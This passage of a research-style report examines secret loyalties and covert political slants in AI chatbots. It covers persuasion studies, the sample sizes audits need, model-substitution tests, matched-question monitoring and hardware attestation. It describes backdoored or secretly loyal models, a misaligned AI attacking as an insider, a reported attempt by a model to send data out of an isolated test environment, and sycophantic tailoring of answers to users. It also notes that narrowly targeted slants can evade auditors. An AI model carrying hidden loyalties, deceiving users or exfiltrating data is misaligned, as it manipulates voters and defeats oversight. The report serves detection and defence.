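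Simple secret loyalties already exist, however. *AIs with Secret Loyalties* reports that researchers can train them into open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and that black-box audits fail to detect the loyalties. This shows that someone who controls the training of such a model can give it a narrow loyalty, but not that an outsider could do the same to a commercial model by planting text on the web.

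An attacker's options depend heavily on their access to training. Banerjee and Aarne list public data as the only route for terrorists, while insiders can reach the training systems directly. They also list a misaligned AI, one that has picked up its own aims in training, as an attacker with the same direct access as an insider. States risk diplomatic consequences and perhaps sanctions, which are mild compared with the criminal prosecution an insider would face.

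### The lack of a confirmed case

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a deliberately installed secret loyalty in a leading commercial model. The example from a deployed product in *AIs with Secret Loyalties* is Grok 4's tendency to look up Musk's views, which xAI called unintended. Banerjee and Aarne's example of planted training data is text that a researcher left for DeepSeek's R1 to learn from, and it helped anyone who wanted to get past the safety rules. The House Homeland Security Committee had classified briefings and company documents, but its report's five headline findings do not include a confirmed backdoor. One finding is only that Chinese models' behaviour "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

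In October 2026 Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with Alibaba, alleged that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a test file to a server in Beijing while running in an isolated test environment, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* (2026). If independent testers reproduce this behaviour, businesses that run the model privately will have good reason to block its internet access. Reproducing it would still not show a secret loyalty, because the model could have learned the server's address from ordinary example code and used it by mistake.

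The lack of a confirmed case is some evidence that secret loyalties are rare, especially in popular open-weight models, which many researchers examine. It is weaker evidence for models that only their vendors can inspect. Attackers may also have had little to gain from installing a secret loyalty until recently. *Secretly loyal AIs* argued in 2025 that an attacker would get nothing valuable from one in Claude Opus 4, then one of Anthropic's best models, because the model was not intelligent enough. Banerjee and Aarne still thought in June 2026 that models lacked the awareness and independence to scheme for someone. Three months later, Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. This skill is different from scheming, but it makes a loyal model much more useful to its principal, so the lack of confirmed cases before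 2026 is a poor guide to how often people will try to install secret loyalties.

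## How small a slant matters and how many tests reveal it

A secret loyalty helps a principal win a referendum only if conversations with the model change how people vote. Stated opinions are easier to measure than votes, and most experiments have measured how far those opinions move after people talk to a chatbot that researchers have told to persuade them.

### What the persuasion experiments found

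Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, published in *Science* in 2025. British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). A summary of the journal version, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, puts the number of people at 42,357. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) reports nearly 77,000 participants, but that figure counts responses. In the more persuasive conditions, opinions moved by 10 points or more on a 100-point scale, and over a third of the effect remained a month later.

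Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, and different instructions in the prompt increased it by up to 27%. Larger models and arguments tailored to the individual made less difference. A check of 466,769 of the models' claims found that the methods that increased persuasion most also made the models less accurate, so an auditor might catch some persuasive models by checking facts. But David Rand, a senior author of this study and the next one, warned that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission" (AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026)).

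Lin, Czarnek and colleagues studied real elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, December 2025). Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 citizens said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the two (Nature Asia, *Chatbots may influence voting intentions*, 2025). Scientific American reports an average shift of a couple of points on a scale from 0 to 100. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes with the pro-Harris model (Bailey and Torres, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, 2025).

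The effect was much larger for a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, which resembles a vote on a bridge more than a presidential race does. *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* (Petrova, 2025) reports that support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points. People probably had firmer opinions about Trump than about psychedelics. Roughly a third of the effect in these experiments lasted more than a month.

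The best evidence on persistence comes from a smaller study with a longer follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Most discussed a British policy with an AI or a human persuader, while a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI was more persuasive than every group of humans, including champion debaters. Among the 2,782 people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

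### From stated opinions to votes

A shift on an opinion scale does not always change a vote. Someone who moves from 20 to 24 still votes no, and someone who moves from 49 to 53 may stay at home. Many voters will also hear the other side's arguments between the conversation and polling day.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both what people thought and what they did. After a conversation of about seven minutes with a chatbot, people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in another. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on opinions had almost no correlation with the effect on signing (0.05). Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from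 people who already supported it. A chatbot could therefore affect a referendum by getting supporters to vote, and a survey of opinions would miss this. However, voting takes much more effort than signing a petition online.

Study conditions also differ from ordinary use. The participants were paid to talk, and in the Nature study they knew that the AI would try to persuade them. The conversations that moved opinions by 12.9 points lasted a median of 14 minutes, with AI replies averaging 294 words. A voter who wants to know what a bridge will cost may read one short answer and leave. When Hackenburg and Wagner's team limited the AI to human-length replies at human typing speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

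Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle to using AI to change people's behaviour is getting them to engage. A tampered version of a popular chatbot would not need to recruit an audience, because its users already come back with questions of their own. Whether small effects add up over many conversations is unknown.

Suppose a million people vote on the bridge, 200,000 of them ask the chatbot about it once, and someone alters 20,000 of the answers to favour yes. If each altered answer raised the reader's chance of voting yes by 12.9 percentage points, about 2,600 votes would switch and the margin would move by half a percentage point. If the effect were only the 1.9 points that remained months later, 380 votes would switch and the margin would move by less than a tenth of a point. The first figure is generous, because it is based on counting a shift in opinion as an equal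 shift in voting, and a single answer as equal to a 14-minute conversation. By this rough estimate, tampering on this scale could decide only a very close referendum.

### Whether people notice a slant

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 American Republicans and Democrats a chatbot to consult about obscure political topics and about how to divide a city's budget. Each person got either a neutral version or one instructed to be liberal or conservative, and nobody was told about the slant. Opinions and budgets generally moved towards the chatbot's side, even among people from the opposite party. Democrats who consulted the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans by 5.5.

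Afterwards, 54% of the people who used a slanted version said it was probably or definitely biased, only slightly better than the 50% or so that guessing between yes and no would give. Those who noticed the bias were influenced about as much as the others, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest difference. The chatbot was also an old model, GPT-3.5.

Slanted writing assistants can also shift users' opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side, and both their posts and their later survey answers moved towards that side. Most did not notice the bias, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users'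 Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports the same outcome in two further experiments with 2,582 people, and warning people beforehand or afterwards did not reduce the shift.

False claims do not seem to alert people either. In the study with the debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had made things up.

A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a model is even-handed. Even an alert user usually has only one answer to judge by, whereas an auditor can collect thousands.

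### How many tests an auditor needs

The simplest case is a blatant answer that a fair model would never give, such as an instruction to vote yes. Suppose it appears independently in a share *p* of conversations. One test misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

To have a 95% chance of including at least one affected conversation, an auditor needs to run *n* tests such that (1 − *p*)^*n* is 0.05, where *p* is the share of conversations affected. When *p* is small, *n* is about 3/*p*. The auditor needs 29 tests if one conversation in ten is affected, and about 3,000 if one in a thousand is. Anthropic expected its hidden safeguard on Fable 5 to affect 0.03% of traffic, so an outsider would have needed about 10,000 randomly chosen conversations for the same chance.

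By the same rule, an auditor who runs 3,000 tests and finds no slant can say with 95% confidence that it appears in fewer than about one in a thousand relevant conversations. In a service with ten million such conversations, up to about 10,000 could still be slanted.

A subtler slant changes how often the model gives an answer that it would sometimes give anyway. The auditor must compare two versions, say May's and June's, and allow for chance. If the true rate of favourable answers is 50%, a sample of 400 will often contain 190 or 210 favourable answers. The sample size needed depends on the significance level and power the auditor chooses. The significance level is the risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, usually set at 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a real change, often set at 80%. Fisher and colleagues used the same two values to decide how many people to recruit.

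For a rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the number of answers needed from each version is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The term in square brackets measures how much answers vary by chance. The denominator is the square of the change, so halving the change roughly quadruples the number of tests needed.

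| Favourable answers rise from 50% to | Answers needed from each version |
|---|---|
| 51% | about 39,200 |
| 52% | about 9,800 |
| 55% | about 1,560 |
| 60% | about 385 |

With 9,800 answers from each version, the measured difference typically differs from the true one by about 0.7 points. The auditor raises an alarm if the measured difference exceeds 1.4 points in either direction, which happens about 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If the true rise is 2 points, the alarm will detect it in four audits out of five.

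For anyone who tests continually, false alarms are a bigger problem than collecting enough answers. A program that asks one question a second would collect 9,800 answers in under three hours. An auditor who makes a fresh comparison every week at the 5% significance level should expect two or three false alarms a year. Tightening the level to 1% cuts this to about one every two years, but raises the number of answers needed from each version to about 14,600.

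These numbers are more reassuring when compared with the votes at stake. In the bridge example, changing 20,000 of 200,000 answers would raise the favourable share from 50% to 60% if the changes were spread evenly over users, and 385 answers from each version would usually reveal it. A rise to 52% is far harder to detect, but it involves only 4,000 changed answers, which would move the margin by about a tenth of a point even on the generous assumption.

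### What the numbers take for granted

To detect a slant, the auditor has to ask about the subject it affects. The New York Times asked Grok 41 questions and could still have missed even a large slant in its answers about a local bridge. If only one test in a hundred concerns the bridge, the auditor needs a hundred times as many tests as when all of them do.

The grader also has to recognise a slanted answer. In the budget experiment, Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in persuasion techniques between the slanted and neutral versions. They differed in what they emphasised, such as security or fairness, and each answer could look reasonable by itself. When slanted answers are rare, false flags can outnumber real ones. If one answer in a thousand is slanted and the grader wrongly flags 1% of fair ones, 3,000 tests will produce about 30 false flags and three real ones. When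 the auditor compares two versions, grading errors make the measured change smaller than the real one. A grader who misjudges 10% of answers in each direction will measure a rise from 50% to 52% as a rise from 50% to 51.6%, and detecting that takes about 15,300 answers from each version.

The comparison also needs an untampered baseline. If the tampering came before the first test, the May and June results will match. If they differ, the cause may be an honest update or the operator switching to another model. A supposedly neutral model is not a safe baseline either. On topics that liberals tend to support, Fisher and colleagues' neutral chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction.

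Finally, the tests have to resemble the conversations of the people affected, because a larger sample cannot make up for testing the wrong conversations. In 1936 the Literary Digest, an American magazine, collected more than two million replies to its presidential poll and predicted that Alf Landon would win, but Franklin Roosevelt carried 46 of the 48 states. The people who replied differed from the electorate, and more replies from the same kinds of people would have reduced the poll's random error without correcting its bias.

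The same applies if all 20,000 changed answers go to undecided voters. The effect on the referendum would be at least as large as before, but an auditor whose questions never read like an undecided voter's would measure 50% in May and 50% in June, whether from 385 answers or 385,000. In the first formula, *p* is the rate in the auditor's own tests, so if *p* is zero, the chance of detection is zero however large *n* is.

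Testing works slightly better if a few of the tests resemble the targeted conversations. Suppose undecided voters get the blatant answer one time in ten, and one in a hundred of the auditor's tests resembles their conversations. The blatant answer then appears in about one test in a thousand, and the auditor needs about 3,000 tests to have a good chance of seeing it. With conversations from real undecided voters, 29 would be enough. Auditors could ask such voters to save and share what the chatbot told them, although the people who volunteer may also differ from those who don't.

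## Testing a served model from outside

An auditor who compares the May and June answers about the bridge has to decide which ones are favourable. A substitution test avoids that judgement. It checks statistically whether a service is running the model it advertises, usually by comparing answers without regard to whether they are fair or correct.

Researchers developed these tests mainly to catch resellers that charge for access to another company's expensive model but answer with a cheap one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) surveyed 17 resellers and checked 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's service for one model). *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 of those endpoints failed an identity check. One reseller that advertised GPT-5 was serving GLM-4-9B, a far smaller Chinese model.

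### How a substitution test works

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes the test that auditors usually start with. The auditor first chooses prompts, which in the paper were 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages for the model to continue. The auditor then sends every prompt about ten times to the service and ten times to a trusted reference copy, such as the published weights of Meta's Llama models running on the auditor's own computer. Repetition is necessary because a model rarely gives exactly the same answer twice.

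Next, the auditor measures how far apart the two sets of answers are. Gao and colleagues take two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same character. Let $s_{AA}$ be the average count for two answers from the service, $s_{BB}$ for two from the reference, and $s_{AB}$ for one from each. The distance is

$$D=s_{AA}+s_{BB}-2s_{AB}$$

If both sets come from the same model, a service answer resembles a reference answer as much as it resembles another service answer, so *D* is close to zero. If the three averages were 12, 12 and 9, *D* would be 6.

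Chance alone produces some distance, so the auditor needs a threshold. The auditor can set one by mixing the answers to each prompt, dealing them at random into two new piles and computing *D* again. Any distance between these piles is due to chance. After repeating this 1,000 times, the auditor finds the value that only 5% of the rounds exceeded and flags the service if the real *D* is larger. An honest service then has about a 5% chance of being flagged.

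The test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as storing the weights less precisely to cut running costs, or adding a hidden watermark to the model's text. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Llama models, and 11 of the endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed every test.

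*Real Money, Fake Models* used the same test and warned that a pass cannot certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the answers the auditor collected.

### Allowing for honest differences

Two honest providers can serve the same model with different system prompts or a different temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. Even trivial differences can affect a test's result. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that Gao's method flagged one provider every time because its service left out the space at the start of each answer. After they put the space back, the method flagged the provider 21% of the time.

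Their own test needs only one answer per prompt from the service. They take 100 questions from a public collection of real chatbot conversations, so the audit looks like ordinary traffic, and have the reference copy answer each one 100 times. The auditor scores every answer by how predictable it is to the reference model, then notes where the service's answer ranks among the reference copy's 100 answers to the same question. These ranks spread evenly from lowest to highest if the two models are the same, so clustering means something has changed.

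*API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for providers that use a cheaper model for only some requests. The test scores each answer by how unlikely the advertised model would be to write it. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the scores somewhat in the same direction, so the test first corrects for any shift shared by the whole batch. It then counts the answers that still look very unlikely. The auditor sets a limit for this count by running the genuine model under a range of ordinary configurations. In the paper, 16 to 19 configurations were used, and the resulting limits were five to eight answers out of 200.

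An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 and took a few minutes of computing. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% across 26 honest endpoints. When 10% of the answers came from another model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The previous release of the same model was the hardest substitute to detect, and in one setting the test almost always missed it.

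Wang and colleagues' test, AgentProv, compares models by the tools they choose rather than the wording of their answers. The auditor gives the model a routine task, such as scheduling a meeting, and offers several tools that would do the job equally well. Models have stable preferences among such tools, partly because vendors now train them to use tools. With 20 tasks and 50 repetitions of each, the test told apart all 630 pairs of models. When Wang and colleagues changed only the system prompt of five models, AgentProv wrongly reported a different model in one of 15 trials (7%), compared with 67% for Gao's test and 53% for Zhu's. With so few trials, AgentProv's true false alarm rate could be as high as about 30%.

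*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests a served model with questions about obscure facts, such as the boiling point of a little-known chemical. It uses questions near the limit of the reference model's knowledge that the model answers the same way each time, whether correctly or not. The auditor then checks whether the service's answers differ from the stored answers more often than the reference model's own repeated answers do. The test caught all 155 substitutions by models in the same or a lower price class. It flagged seven of 28 endpoints on six resale platforms, and six of those seven were advertised as Claude models. An audit of GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model to test, cost about $0.67.

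| Test | What it compares | Trusted reference | False alarms when the provider adds a system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Characters in repeated answers | Published weights, the vendor's service or earlier answers | 10 of 15 trials |
| Zhu and colleagues | Rank of each answer among 100 reference answers | Published weights | 8 of 15 trials |
| *API-TAIL* | Number of very surprising answers | Published weights | 79% and 99% of audits of one endpoint |
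| AgentProv | Choice between equivalent tools | Published weights or the vendor's service | 1 of 15 trials |
| KBF | Recall of obscure facts | The vendor's service | 0 of 30 trials, some without an added prompt |

The rates come from different experiments, so only the three with 15 trials are directly comparable.

### Why these tests say little about a slant

Suppose a company that hosts an open model leaves the weights unchanged but adds a line to its system prompt telling the model to favour the bridge. The service would probably pass AgentProv and KBF, because the line would affect neither the model's choice of calendar tool nor its recall of boiling points. This is the intended result, since an added prompt does not mean that a reseller has swapped the model. But the better a test is at ignoring legitimate prompts, the less able it is to detect a harmful one.

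Tests that compare text are more likely to detect the line about the bridge, but they also flag harmless prompts. Wang and colleagues found that a system prompt of a single space made Gao's test flag three of five models. Of the 75 endpoints they examined on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, 44% departed from the model's official prompt format, some because of hidden system prompts. An auditor who used a text test on such a market would get many alarms without knowing which ones concerned politics.

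In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a test that repeatedly asks a model to pick from a short list, such as letters or colours. The test costs less than five cents for 250 requests. They acknowledge that when it raises an alarm, it cannot show whether the cause is another model, retrieved documents, a tool or some other part of the service.

An alarm is more useful if the provider discloses its system prompt. The auditor can then repeat the test with the same prompt on the reference copy, and any remaining difference needs another explanation. Token counts can show whether there is a system prompt. Wang and colleagues compared providers' reported token counts with their own and found signs of hidden prompts at five of nine endpoints. The 1,240 extra tokens in requests to Grok 4.7 were a similar clue.

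Substitution tests are better suited to a slant that a hosting company adds by training. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model further on computer code and then tested it on unrelated Wikipedia passages. After 42 training steps, the test detected the change more than half the time. Zhu and colleagues detected further training on just 500 examples. If a host retrained an open model to favour the bridge, questions on unrelated subjects might therefore reveal that the weights had changed. Both experiments used small models, and neither tried to make the change narrow.

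### The missing reference copy

To compare a service with the genuine model, an auditor needs access to the genuine model. If the model is open, the auditor can download the weights, but any slant the vendor trained into them will also be in the reference copy. If a reseller offers a closed model, the auditor can use the vendor's official service as the reference, so this audit also depends on trusting the vendor.

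If the model is closed and the vendor itself is under suspicion, the auditor has no independent copy to compare it with. Wang and colleagues say their test does not apply without a trusted reference. Buying the same model from several cloud companies helps a little, because comparing them could expose a swap by one host. Fang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 through five providers and found no significant difference from the reference. But all the hosts get the weights from the same vendor, so comparing them would not reveal tampering in the weights the vendor supplied.

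Gao and colleagues suggest comparing a service's answers with its past ones, but an ordinary update can then cause an alarm. When Fang and colleagues retested 11 endpoints after almost six months, ten still matched their stored answers. The eleventh, GLM-5, disagreed with 16.5% of its stored answers, up from 4.2%. An auditor who saw this would know that something had changed, but not whether the change affected political answers.

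### Asking the same questions every day

The simplest way to look directly for a slant is to regularly ask the model a fixed set of questions about the subjects the slant would affect. The New York Times put the same 41 questions to Grok under different saved prompts. An auditor who starts early enough doesn't need saved prompts, because they can record the answers as they change.

Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, tested five chatbot configurations from Mistral, Google and Anthropic twice a day for 30 days before the 2026 US midterm elections. Each time, the chatbots scored 40 actions by the last four presidential administrations from −5 (very harmful) to +5 (very beneficial). They also scored 15 hypothetical reforms, which brought the total to 16,500 judgments. Vasilyev used the ordinary chat interfaces, so the answers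 reflect the companies' own prompts, routers and search tools.

The scores were fairly stable. When the same chatbot scored the same action twice in a day, the results differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. For four of the five configurations, scores given 25 days apart differed by only 0.46 to 0.62 points. But Vasilyev identified three changes in the services that shifted the scores and left little or no trace in the interface:

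- Mistral's chat service changed in the middle of the month, and its scores stayed different for the rest of it. Scores 25 days apart differed by about 1.0 point.
- Claude Sonnet 5 scored differently on six days, when it also said that its knowledge ended in August 2026 and not in January.
- Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral answers on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5.

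An auditor looking for tampering would have investigated all three. They look more like routine changes to the services, and the timing of the last one suggests a connection with the new release. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) covers an earlier campaign in which, according to Vasilyev's summary, researchers queried twelve models almost daily and found both gradual drift and sudden changes. Some of the sudden changes coincided with known updates, and nobody has explained the others.

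The way an auditor asks also affects the answers. Vasilyev shuffled the list of items each day, which probably explains why scores from consecutive days differed more than scores from the same day. For most of the chatbots, this difference was at least as large as the drift over the following three weeks. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) cites evidence that measured political positions also depend on the wording, the answer format and the order of the options. An auditor should therefore use several wordings in each round, so that the result doesn't depend on one of them, and keep the wordings, the answer format and the order of items and options the same between rounds.

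The questions also need to be balanced. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) counted 36 right-leaning statements and 20 left-leaning ones in the Political Compass Test, a popular questionnaire. A model that tends to agree with whatever it reads would therefore score as right-leaning. Repeating the questionnaire does not solve this, because an update that made the model more agreeable would seem to move it to the right.

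Vasilyev also cites a 2026 study by Barmettler, which found that models' abstract political positions did not predict how they would vote in actual referendums. Before a vote on a bridge, the question set should therefore include the ballot question.

### Changing only one detail

Matched questions are identical except for one detail, such as the person, party or country they mention. An auditor could ask whether voters should worry that a company building a bridge went 20% over budget on its last project, then ask the same question about a rival firm. CrowdStrike used a similar method in its coding tasks, changing only the description of the customer.

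Vendors run similar tests on their own models. According to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026), Anthropic uses pairs of prompts that ask for opposing positions, and OpenAI writes each of about 500 prompts in five versions with different slants.

Different answers to matched questions are not necessarily unfair, because the two firms or countries may really differ. A change in the gap between the answers is more informative. If $f_A$ is the share of favourable answers about the builder and $f_B$ the share about its rival, the auditor can track

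$$\Delta=(f_A-f_B)_{\text{June}}-(f_A-f_B)_{\text{May}}$$

Suppose the shares were 50% and 48% in May. If an update makes the model more cautious about everyone and both shares fall, to 40% and 38%, Δ is zero. If they instead become 52% and 41%, the gap grows from 2 points to 11, so Δ is 9 points. Estimating Δ requires a larger sample because the auditor compares four uncertain shares instead of two.

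Ordinary releases can change such results considerably. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scored models on how consistent their sentiment and helpfulness were across matched political questions. The average of the two scores fell from 64.7% for GPT-5 to 43.0% for GPT-5.2, and was 57.2% for GPT-5.5. It also fell from 67.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 48.4% for Grok 4.3.

An auditor looking for a slant shown only to undecided voters has to change the user and keep the question the same. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems in which only the user's political identity differed. The user revealed it in small talk, asked a political question and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models from different developers scored the answers, and Timoneda checked their scores against human coding. Timoneda counted refusals as results, because a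 system can also treat people unequally by answering only some of them.

On abortion, GPT took each user's side, while Gemma, an open model from Google, took no position with anyone. Claude stated its position to strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never to others. Grok 4.3 adapted its answers to the views of conservatives but not liberals. The older Grok 3 had adapted to both, but the two versions had about the same average position, so a single bias score would not have shown the change. An auditor could adapt this design to the referendum with users who are for the bridge, against it or undecided.

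### Why a change does not show intent

Timoneda's results do not show that xAI wanted Grok to treat liberals differently. Training on people's ratings tends to make models agree with their users, and this probably contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. All six systems also went along with the user's opinion of pineapple on pizza, which is unlikely to have been planned as propaganda. The change in Grok could have come from training, a system prompt or a filter. Timoneda notes that outsiders usually cannot tell which, because developers disclose only part of the process.

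The pattern of a change can make an innocent explanation more or less likely. An update that shifts answers on hundreds of subjects is probably a new model or a new general instruction. A shift that affects one builder and one group of voters, and begins during the campaign, is more suspicious. Even then, the cause could be a newspaper article about the builder that the service's search tool had started to find. The auditor can check the sources the answers cite and, where the service allows it, repeat the questions with search turned off. If the shift remains, the auditor can ask the operator what it changed on the day the answers shifted.

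## Attestation of the model and its instructions

When an auditor asks an operator what it changed on a particular day, the operator can give any answer it likes. Attestation would let the auditor check that answer against signed evidence. Attestation combines a hash, which identifies a file, with a signature, a report from the processor and a public log.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short number, often 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A customer who knows the hash of the model an auditor tested can therefore check whether another file is the same model. Changing one weight out of billions gives a completely different hash, so the hash cannot show whether a change was large or small.

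Hashes work for system prompts too. An operator that wants to keep its prompt secret can publish only the hash. Outsiders could then see that the prompt changed three weeks before a referendum, for example, but not what changed. Many prompts include the date or the user's saved preferences, so the hash would change even when the operator's instructions had not. The operator would have to hash the fixed text separately and let an auditor check the software that fills in the rest.

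A signature shows who released a file, which a hash alone does not. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, points out that the team that trains a model is usually not the team that deploys it, so the file changes hands before it reaches users. In April 2025, OpenSSF released version 1.0 of a tool that signs models of any format and size, according to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025). The tool can use Sigstore, a free signing service. The customer enters the identity they expect, such as the vendor's release account, and the tool checks whether that identity signed the file (Sigstore, *Taming the Wild West of ML*). The industry coalition CoSAI approved its own guidance, *Signing ML Artifacts*, in September 2025.

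According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), a valid signature confirms that a model is "exactly what was intended by its creators", but the signature would still be valid if somebody tampered with the file before the vendor signed it, as happened at SolarWinds. Users of a hosted service also never see the file, so the host could check the signature and then serve a different model.

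### What the processor reports

A trusted execution environment can provide evidence of what the host is running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a version in which the processor encrypts memory with keys that the machine's owner does not have, and detects tampering with that memory. The processor also signs a hash of the software it loaded at launch, called a measurement. Certificates link the signing key to the manufacturer.

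Large models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the GPU needs its own attestation report. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains how Nvidia's GPUs produce one. Each chip derives a signing key from a permanent secret it contains and measurements of its built-in software (firmware). A chain of five certificates links that key to Nvidia.

The GPU's report identifies its firmware and driver, but not the model. To attest the model and its instructions, the measured software on the main processor has to hash the weights and system prompt as it loads them, then either refuse any that don't match the expected hashes or add the hashes to the signed report. A service can therefore truthfully advertise attested hardware without having attested its weights or prompt.

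This protection now slows models only slightly if the software is well configured. Asad and Grunseid measured a throughput loss of 1 to 3% on Nvidia's Blackwell chips in that case, and 30 to 40% otherwise. One model with 229 billion weights lost about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. Asad and Grunseid both work at Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field. They measured only speed and assumed that the protection was secure. Nvidia's previous generation, the H100, did not encrypt the GPU's own memory or the direct links between GPUs, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). The Blackwell generation encrypts both.

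### A request to Apple's Private Cloud Compute

A user whose device receives a valid report still doesn't know whether other people are getting a different version. To address this, the operator can keep a transparency log, which is a public list of the hashes of every release, and regularly publish one hash computed from the whole list. Removing or altering an old entry would change that hash, and people can compare it to check whether they are all seeing the same list.

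Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI features that are too demanding for a phone. Suppose a user asks one of these features to summarise the arguments about the bridge. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the request goes through these steps:

1. The phone puts together the question, the model it wants and the settings. It leaves out identifying details and attaches a single-use credential, which shows that the request is valid but not who sent it.
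2. A relay run by another company hides the phone's network address. Apple's load balancer, which spreads requests over many servers, then offers the phone a small group of them.
3. The phone checks each server's certificate and compares its signed measurements with the releases in Apple's public log.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed can read it. If none passed, it sends nothing.
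5. A server answers, then deletes the request.

Apple designed these checks for privacy, but they also make tampering harder. A secretly altered release would fail the third step unless Apple had put it in the log, where outsiders could see it. The load balancer can't identify users, so nobody can use it to send particular people to special servers. However, the model has to process the question, so a tampered model could still respond differently to someone who sounds undecided.

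Apple promises to publish each release for inspection within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update replaces it. A release could therefore be logged and used throughout the last three weeks of the referendum campaign, but become available to researchers only after the vote. Apple protects model files on the servers against changes in the same way as code. But it lists only the operating system, applications and other executable programs for publication, not the weights, so researchers may have to judge the model's political leanings by asking it questions.

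Apple also writes the phone's software, which accepts only cloud software that Apple has approved. So the design protects strongly against an intruder or a rogue administrator, but it protects against Apple itself only if outsiders inspect the releases and the phone's software. A chatbot in a web browser would be harder to protect, because the operator usually sends the checking code each time the user opens the page.

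In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a ledger of the Google hardware, which Apple can add to but can't edit undetected. At least two independent manufacturers have to vouch for the software wherever a compromised component could leak users' data. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), a separate assurance report, covers the company's controls over server preparation up to April 2026.

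### Other AI services in 2026

Google runs its Gemini models in a similar service, Private AI Compute, on its own chips. The security company NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing the service, including parts of its attestation and its transparency log. Google called this outside review a foundational step and said it plans to add further attestation. Like Apple, Google presents its service as a way to keep users' data private, not as a way to check the instructions behind an answer. Google Cloud also gives developers tools to build apps that encrypt prompts so that only an attested server can read them. A business could use such tools to offer an attested chatbot.

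Most users of commercial models have nothing like this. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) states that users currently cannot check whether a response came from the model the developer names. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a survey from August 2026, concludes that the best evidence a company can show an auditor from a production service is a log of its requests, and that Amazon's Bedrock does not keep one by default. Anthropic outlined an attested design in 2025 but called it "just a sketch".

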